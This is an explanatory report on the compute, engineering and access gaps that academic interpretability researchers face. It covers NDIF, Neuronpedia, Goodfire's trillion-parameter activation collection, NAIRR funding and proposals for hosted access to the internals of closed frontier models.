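There is still no good survey of access in 2026. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) takes its figure from the 2024 survey of 50 people. It also shows that American researchers' use of national computing resources is uneven. From 2014 to 2023, people at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category, accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three quarters of the computing time.

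Having fewer GPUs doesn't prevent influential work. Chen and colleagues found that the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the reported computing capability in 2020–2023, but only 27–32% of the citations. However, citation counts leave out experiments that nobody tried because the model wouldn't fit on their GPUs.

### How large are the models on the shared services?

The table compares the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 with the largest models researchers can study through each service or tool.

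| What researchers can use | Largest model | Parameters | Size of Kimi K2.6 relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF, loaded on request | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1.5 times |
| NDIF, kept ready | Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 14 times |
| Neuronpedia, any tool | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 3.5 times |
| Neuronpedia, SAE features | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 14 times |
| circuit-tracer, transcoders | Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 37 times |

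The compute gap is small for someone who only wants to read or change activations, and much larger for someone who wants labelled features or a circuit graph.

NDIF's largest node could barely hold a trillion-parameter model, because at 8 bits per parameter the weights would take up 1,000 of its 1,130 GB. Other academic hardware can already run models of this size. The National Research Platform's *Available Models* lists a trillion-parameter Kimi and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5, both still being tested. However, the platform seems to let users query these models but not read their activations.

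Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how far behind a service is. A newer model can be both smaller and more capable than DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues similarly note that Qwen 2 72B was strong for its size but still weaker than Llama-3.1-405B. The comparison also leaves out the leading closed models, because their developers keep the sizes secret.

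### Goodfire's overnight run

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes what a well-funded group can do with a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire wanted to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the Kimi series. Useful SAEs for small models can be trained on only tens of millions of tokens, but Goodfire judged that this one needed billions. It collected one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression.

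At 100 tokens per second, this would take almost a year. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second on a node with eight GPUs, so ten nodes could finish in about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

Goodfire achieved this speed by modifying SGLang, an open-source engine for serving language models. Such engines are fast because they batch text from many requests together and split long documents into chunks. Goodfire's engineers had to copy the activations off the GPUs without stalling the model, then match each one to its token and document. They saved some work by reading the residual stream at a point where the eight GPUs had already combined their results.

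Goodfire doesn't name the type of GPU or give a cost, but the GPU time was probably cheap. Ten nodes for six hours is about 480 GPU-hours. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the run would cost about $900. Newer GPUs could cost several times as much, bringing the total to a few thousand dollars.

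A university group with one suitable eight-GPU node could in principle do the same collection in two and a half days. It would also need 33 TB of storage and someone able to modify the serving engine. So the run is better evidence of a gap in engineering than in computing power.

Goodfire is describing its own work, in a post that ends by advertising jobs. It shows some of the resulting features and says it could steer the model's reasoning while the model was writing, but it gives no measure of how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations or how good the features are. The speed is believable because the arithmetic works, but the post doesn't show that features from a trillion-parameter model are as useful as those from a smaller one.

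### What does the spending ratio mean?

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 320,000 times NDIF's average annual funding of $2.25 million, from a $9 million award over four years.

The two sums pay for different things. The companies are buying chips and data centres, mostly to train models, serve customers and rent out computing power, so little of the money can be for interpretability. NDIF's award also pays for software and training, but doesn't include what Illinois contributes by running the machines.

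Interpretability also needs far less computing than training does. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while a forward pass takes about two. Suppose a model has $N$ parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly what Meta reports for Llama-3.1-405B. Running 3 billion tokens through the model, as Goodfire did, then takes this fraction of the training computation:

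$$\frac{2N \times 3 \times 10^{9}}{6N \times 1.5 \times 10^{13}} = \frac{1}{15{,}000}$$

Most experiments are far smaller than Goodfire's. Patching a few thousand short prompts involves perhaps 100,000 tokens, which would make the fraction another 30,000 times smaller.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training Pythia-6.9B, a 7-billion-parameter model, would take 170 days on academic hardware (four A100 GPUs) with the best settings they found. The same four GPUs can run an existing model ten times that size in seconds. Academia has fallen far behind industry in training models. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

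The gap is smaller in GPUs than in dollars. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* notes that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced one of 350,000, about 1,200 times as many. Those figures are old, and most of Meta's GPUs were not for interpretability either.

Frontier laboratories don't seem to publish their interpretability teams' computing budgets, which would be a more useful comparison for NDIF. The closest available comparison is Goodfire's run, which used 80 GPUs for one night. NDIF has 32 for the whole country, and only eight of those are H200s.

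### Four separate shortages

Academics who want to study large models may lack the hardware to run them, the computing time to train SAEs and transcoders, engineers, or permission to see inside closed models. These shortages differ in size, and a researcher may face only one.

For open-weight models, the shortage of hardware to run them is the smallest of these shortages. A group needs one large node, often for only minutes at a time. Groups with four A100s can study models of about 70 billion parameters on their own, and NDIF extends this to 671 billion.

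Training SAEs and transcoders takes much more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 3,800 H100 hours for Gemma-2-9B, roughly eight times the GPU time of Goodfire's collection run, even though Gemma-2-9B is less than a hundredth the size of the model Goodfire used. That is about 40 days on four H100s, which few academics have. Storage is also a problem because a circuit graph needs transcoders for every layer. If the activations for each layer of a 60-layer model took up 33 TB, the full set would take up about 2,000 TB, although a team could reduce this by training on activations as the model produces them.

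Adding GPUs doesn't add the engineers needed to use them, and NDIF itself has only three engineers. Several years ago, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, and more of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, describes the findings as contrary to the popular view that compute is the main barrier. But the survey covered AI in general, where many projects use small models, and "talent" can mean research ability as well as engineering skill.

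More computing power doesn't give researchers access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this lack of access a key limitation of their system. A university with 10,000 H100s can't read any activations from Claude or Gemini unless the developer allows it, while an interpretability researcher at Anthropic can study Claude directly. Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Neuronpedia are only a partial exception, because outsiders can't test them with interventions.

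## How much of the gap can shared services close?

Shared services can close most of the gap in running large open-weight models, because each researcher needs the model only for short periods and others can use it in between. They help much less with training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders, which occupies GPUs for weeks. So far, they have not given researchers access to the internals of closed models.

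### Where the saving comes from

As an illustration, suppose a researcher wants Llama-3.1-405B at 16 bits for a two-week project. The weights need at least eleven 80 GB GPUs, and holding those for 14 days uses

$$11 \times 14 \times 24 = 3{,}696 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At $1.85 per GPU-hour, the long-term A100 price from Khandelwal and colleagues, this costs about $6,800. If 50 researchers share one loaded copy, each researcher's share is about 74 GPU-hours, or $137.

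All of this saving comes from reducing idle time. Two weeks contain 336 hours, so if the model runs one job at a time, each of the 50 researchers can have it for 6.7 hours. Someone who loaded a private copy for those 6.7 hours would also use about 74 GPU-hours, plus a few minutes for loading. But exploratory research rarely happens in one continuous block. People run something, look at the result for an hour, fix a bug and try again. If they give the GPUs back in between, they have to rejoin the queue.

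Some clusters don't let people keep GPUs idle. On the National Research Platform, users must keep their GPUs more than 40% busy and risk a ban if they break the rules, according to UW–Madison's guide for researchers, *National Research Platform (NRP)*. A private copy of a large model, used for a few minutes at a time, would probably fall below that minimum.

The gain shrinks as people use the model more. If $N$ researchers each keep it busy for $b$ hours in a period of $T$ hours, they need at least

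$$\text{copies} = \left\lceil \frac{Nb}{T} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 50 researchers over two weeks, this gives:

| Busy hours per researcher | Copies needed | GPU-hours per researcher | Saving over a private copy held for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 74 | 50-fold |
| 6.7 | 1 | 74 | 50-fold |
| 33.6 | 5 | 370 | 10-fold |
| 168 | 25 | 1,848 | 2-fold |
| 336 | 50 | 3,696 | None |

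These figures are optimistic because they assume requests never overlap. In the simplest queueing model, where jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is $\rho/(1-\rho)$ times the average job length, where $\rho$ is the share of time the model is busy. At two hours per researcher, $\rho$ is 0.3 and the average wait is less than half a job length. When $\rho$ is 0.9, it is nine job lengths. A shared service therefore needs substantial spare capacity to keep waits short.

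One long job can also block other users. Collecting activations for 3 billion tokens, as Goodfire did, would occupy a single eight-GPU node for about two and a half days. NDIF has only one node of that size, so a similar job there would prevent anyone else from using the largest models during that time.

Batching could let more people share each copy of a model. Jetstream2, a research cloud at Indiana University, runs gpt-oss-120b on two H100s. Each of its model servers can handle hundreds of requests at once, though requests slow down under heavy load, according to Jetstream2's *Inference Service Overview*. If NDIF could combine interventions as efficiently as Jetstream2 combines chat requests, far more than 50 people could share a copy. But this would mostly help with short prompts, since a large job can fill the GPUs by itself.

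### Finished dictionaries are easier to share than GPUs

Training SAEs and transcoders is close to the bottom row of the table. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B would take about 3,800 H100 hours to train, and a well-run training job leaves little idle GPU time for anyone else to use. If ten groups each train a set, they need about 38,000 hours whether or not they share the machines.

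Downloading activations from NDIF and training locally wouldn't help much either. Goodfire's 33 TB would take more than six days to transfer at 60 MB per second, the network speed in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' comparison with Petals. Researchers can avoid the transfer by training inside an nnsight session, but then the training occupies the shared model.

It makes more sense to train a dictionary once and publish it. If 100 groups use the same Gemma transcoders, the training compute works out to 38 GPU-hours per group, and they can all download the files without slowing each other down. Neuronpedia may therefore do more than NDIF to relieve this shortage, even though it has fewer large models.

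Many of these dictionaries come from companies, including Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted interface to the internals of models such as Llama 3.3 70B, and promised to release the SAEs behind it. Researchers who depend on such releases have to accept the company's choice of models and layers. When a new model comes out, somebody has to pay to train new dictionaries for it.

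Universities could pay for more GPU time than they do. At $1.85 per hour, 3,800 hours would cost about $7,000, and an ordinary research grant could cover even several times that. The federal National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) could also provide the time. According to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post on a commercial funding site, NVIDIA contributes at least four DGX nodes to a project for at least a month. DGX nodes normally have eight GPUs each, so that is about 23,000 GPU-hours. If the GPUs are H100s, a team could train six sets of transcoders like the one for Gemma-2-9B.

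Applicants to NAIRR submit a form and a three-page document, and can expect a decision by the end of the following month. A group that wants to make dictionaries should therefore ask NAIRR for whole machines, publish the dictionaries on Neuronpedia, and use NDIF for experiments on models too big for its own GPUs.

### How much engineering can open tools replace?

The European trial of NDIF's software is the best evidence that ordinary university groups can run it. Working within a master's programme, Heithoff and colleagues installed NDIF from its public guide and adapted it to their server. Few groups could have written such a system from scratch.

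They also moved part of it to a very different machine at Friedrich-Alexander University (FAU) in Erlangen, which had eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB of memory each. That is 1,536 GB in total, more than NDIF's largest node has. Most of the PyTorch code worked after small changes.

The supercomputer's rules caused more problems than its chips. NDIF runs in Docker, a software-packaging system that needs administrator rights, which FAU does not give to ordinary users. The team had to rebuild the core services in Apptainer, another packaging system, which lacked several features they relied on. FAU's cluster also allocates GPUs for limited periods, but a shared model has to stay loaded. This suggests that more ordinary supercomputer time wouldn't give interpretability researchers another NDIF unless the computing centre also changed how it schedules jobs.

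Coding agents should help with much of this work. NDIF already publishes a manual for them, and they are well suited to writing nnsight experiments because the programs are short and many mistakes cause an immediate error, which the agent can use to correct the code.

Mistakes that don't cause error messages are more worrying. An agent might read a vector before the model rescales it instead of after, and the experiment would still produce plausible numbers. Experienced engineers make such mistakes too, as Lin found when he compared his engine's outputs with those of other engines. A user can ask the agent to run the same experiment on a small model with a second library and compare the activations, but this takes some knowledge of what should match.

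Better agents may not narrow the gap between academics and frontier laboratories, even if they make academics much more productive. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum essay, warns that laboratory employees' advantage in model access over outside safety researchers may grow. If laboratories use their best coding agents internally before releasing them, their own interpretability teams benefit first.

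Agents also do not remove the need for someone to keep a public service running. NDIF's three engineers still have to deal with a node that fails at night or a user whose job blocks everyone else's.

### What other public services let researchers see

The US already pays for several services that run large open models, but most of them only return text.

| Service | What researchers get | Largest model | Can they change activations? |
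|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | nnsight on hosted models | 671 billion parameters | Yes |
| Jetstream2's inference service | Chat and a text API | 120 billion | No |
| National Research Platform's hosted models | Chat and a text API | 1 trillion, still in testing | No |
| National Research Platform's GPUs | Time on GPUs | Whatever fits | Yes, on their own copy |
| NAIRR | Time on supercomputers and commercial clouds | Whatever fits | Yes, on their own copy |

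Jetstream2's service is free and has no usage limit for people with an ACCESS account. On 6 October 2026 it offered four models on six H100s. It changes the models often, which is sensible for people who want good answers but awkward for anyone studying one network, because an interpretability project can easily take longer than a model stays available. Jetstream2 removed Llama-3.3-70B after less than six months and DeepSeek-R1 after 15 months.

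The National Research Platform allows each user only two simultaneous requests to its trillion-parameter Kimi model, compared with 16 for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. Researchers can also run their own models on the platform's GPUs. But interactive sessions are limited to two GPUs and six hours, and A100s require a special request, so this mainly suits small models.

These services could perhaps offer access to activations without buying many more GPUs. Jetstream2 runs all four of its models on vLLM, which nnsight and Neuronpedia's interp-engine can now work with. The hard part would be keeping users' experiments separate. The National Research Platform, for instance, stores replies and gives the same reply to anyone who sends an identical prompt. A service that allowed interventions would have to turn off this caching for edited runs, or one researcher could receive the results of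 another's experiment.

NAIRR is much broader. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and it was due to expire two years later (Government Executive, 2026). In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into lasting infrastructure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and the award is $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That is the maximum in NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).

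At $7 million a year, the centre gets about three times NDIF's average annual funding, but it won't add GPUs because NSF's call rules out spending the money on buying or operating the hardware that researchers use. The centre will run a national portal, help users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing. Bruch reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, so such help could reach many more people than NDIF does.

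NSF lists interpretability among NAIRR's goals, alongside security and trust. But a NAIRR user who wants to change activations in Llama-3.1-405B gets machines and has to load the model themselves. The new portal could save such users that work by sending them to NDIF, which would also bring NDIF users from outside its existing community.

NSF will review the centre after two years and could renew it for another five. When NSF published its call, Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale NAIRR, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. The centre is a firmer commitment than the pilot was, but it still depends on NSF's budget.

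European universities have built similar text services. RWTH Aachen University's *LLM Hosting* offers open models through an API and a web page, mainly so that researchers can process sensitive data without sending it to a company. FAU runs a similar service with vLLM. According to its *Request LLM API key & documentation*, FAU gives priority to its sponsors and then to Bavarian universities, and warns other academics to expect a refusal.

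Neither is a substitute for NDIF. Heithoff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Europe had no equivalent, and that supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland weren't set up for interactive work on a model's internals. Their service was meant to fill this gap for researchers in Britain and the EU, but it was a trial with 16 users.

### Opening closed models without releasing them

A company could let outsiders study its model without giving them the weights. It would keep the model on its own machines, accept experiments written with a library like nnsight, and return only the values the researcher saved. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say this is technically feasible and encourage commercial providers to build it into their products. Anthropic's Garçon already did much of this for the company's own researchers in 2021, so the basic software isn't the obstacle.

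In a memo making the case for NDIF, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, its director argues that both of the usual ways to release a model have serious faults (Bau, 2024). If a company keeps a model closed, independent scientists can't study it, and society is less prepared for problems nobody predicted. But a company that publishes the weights can't take them back. His example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make sexual abuse material after Stability AI released it.

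Hosted access to internals could let researchers experiment on the model while the host could still update or withdraw it. Bau suggests that companies could choose among several hosts, some with technical protection against theft and others that are neutral because they don't compete with the developer or the users. He describes the NSF-funded service as a pilot for this plan.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what they would need from such a service. Some had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access to the most capable models. Interpretability was one of the most demanding fields, since it often requires researchers to read and change a model's internals.

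Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies offer a "research API" to trusted researchers. Its core features would include output token probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning and families of related models, but not activations. They expected access to internals to become more important if interpretability produced reliable tests of a model's safety. Interpretability researchers might reply that this is circular, because outsiders can't show that their methods work on frontier models until they can try them on those models.

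### Would it be safe for the companies?

The most obvious fear is that someone would steal the weights. Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the service. A trillion-parameter model takes 2 TB at 16 bits. If the host capped downloads at 10 GB a day across all users, even a thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to copy the model, and the host should notice long before then.

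Most NDIF experiments would fit within a limit like this. One residual-stream vector from Llama-3.1-405B is about 33 KB, so 10 GB a day is enough for 300,000 of them. But at that rate, Goodfire's 33 TB of activations would take nine years. Anyone who wanted an SAE for the closed model would have to train it on the company's machines or get one from the company.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because some contain very little information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture. nnsight normally reveals much more, because the stand-in model on the user's laptop includes the name and shape of every layer. A company could give users access to only a few points in the model, under generic names, but the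 length of an activation vector would still reveal the model's width.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also acknowledge that access to internals could help people exploit a model. This matters more for a closed frontier model than for an open one, because an attacker couldn't download an equally capable model and alter it instead. Careful vetting would reduce the risk but would exclude many of the people NDIF wants to reach.

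To provide access, companies would also need staff to approve users, watch for abuse and fix failed experiments. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably solve most of these problems with safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a staff member who deals with outside evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also recommends access that expires after a set time.

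More advanced methods are less ready. Secure enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, according to Charnock and colleagues. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that lets someone work on data without seeing all of it.

Bau's defence against weight theft is fairly convincing. The case about trade secrets and misuse is weaker, particularly because nnsight has replaced the intervention graph with captured Python code and NDIF has not published an updated safety argument.

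### Has any company agreed?

As of October 2026, no company appears to have opened a closed frontier model to outside researchers in this way. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues write that they know of no closed model that provides its internal states. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), the interfaces of most widely used models provide, at best, the probabilities of output tokens.

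Even evaluators who test models for companies usually get only text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. Evaluators often have little time as well. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some individuals have had more access. Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, employee-level access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). There may be other private arrangements. But Anthropic's regular programme for outside safety researchers gives them about $1,000 of API credit, which buys more text but no access to activations. Goodfire's Ember was a commercial interface to model internals, but it ran open models.

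Regulation might change this before commercial interest does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators see only outputs. The middle level adds limited access to internals, which can include activations, and the highest gives full access, including gradients and fine-tuning. They suggest full access for models with a step change in capabilities, or when a release decision depends on the evaluation.

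If companies gave evaluators access to internals on these terms, the first outsiders to see a closed model's activations would be a few vetted people looking for dangerous capabilities. A doctoral student studying how the model adds numbers would still have no access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated access programme, which could be better for that student because the company wouldn't decide alone whose research is worthwhile.

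### Do researchers need the largest models?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare NDIF to the shared instruments, databases and facilities that opened up other sciences. An astronomer at a small university can apply for time on a telescope the university could never build, and NDIF would give similar access to someone who wants to study Llama-3.1-405B. The comparison works well for open-weight models, since everyone can examine the same model and check one another's results. But large telescopes are worth the money because they show things that small ones can't. The case for a large shared model similarly depends on whether it contains mechanisms that researchers couldn't find in a model that fits on one GPU.

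One can reasonably argue that small models are enough for most purposes. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers because they wanted to understand the simplest models first and work up. A researcher with a small model can run an experiment hundreds of times in an afternoon and may be able to trace a whole mechanism. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NDIF, also accept that capable mid-sized models such as Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B may be part of the solution.

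The belief study by Prakash and colleagues supports both sides. Results from the 405-billion-parameter model mainly confirmed those from the 70-billion-parameter model, but none of the models below 14 billion parameters could do the task reliably. GPT-2 would have been useless for this question because researchers can't find the mechanism for an ability the model lacks.

Replications of the Jacobian lens are a similar reason for caution. One succeeded on a 27-billion-parameter model and another failed on GPT-2, though they used different tests. The model size a researcher needs probably depends on the behaviour being studied, so finding the smallest model that shows that behaviour would be more useful than arguing about small models in general.

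Shared services also leave out the most capable models, which companies keep closed. Even NDIF's largest models date from 2025 or earlier. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had given up projects because some of the behaviours they wanted to study appeared only in the most capable models. If those models also work differently inside, researchers using public tools may end up explaining systems that few people still use.

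*Surrogate Fidelity* addresses the "surrogate problem", the question of when we can learn about a closed model by measuring an open one. EleutherAI and Goodfire reproduced many of Anthropic's circuit-tracing findings on open models, so at least some mechanisms seem to be common to models from different developers. But the researchers knew what to look for. It is less clear how often a discovery on an open model would hold for a closed one, and only the closed model's developer can check.

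Similar behaviour isn't enough to show that two models compute their answers in the same way. In circuit tracing, for example, the corrected replacement model matches the original model's output exactly but responds differently to interventions.

Older open models also have the advantage of staying the same. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% on a test of recognising prime numbers, and that the GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. Nobody can repeat an experiment on those versions, but a study of Llama-3.1-405B should still be repeatable in ten years if someone keeps a copy of the weights.

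Open weights may not be enough either. Michaelov and colleagues rule out closed models for research on a model's internal mechanisms and say open weights are sufficient only "sometimes". To find out why a model learned a feature, researchers may need the training data or the code, which most developers of large open-weight models don't release. They might learn more about this from a fully open 32-billion-parameter model than from a trillion-parameter one with an unknown training history.

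A frontier laboratory could test how well open models stand in for its own without giving anyone access. It could repeat a published intervention on an open model, such as Prakash and colleagues' test that made the model answer "beer", on a closed model and report whether the answer changed in the same way. Reporting the result would reveal much less about the model's design than sharing activations would, and the test would take one researcher a few hours.
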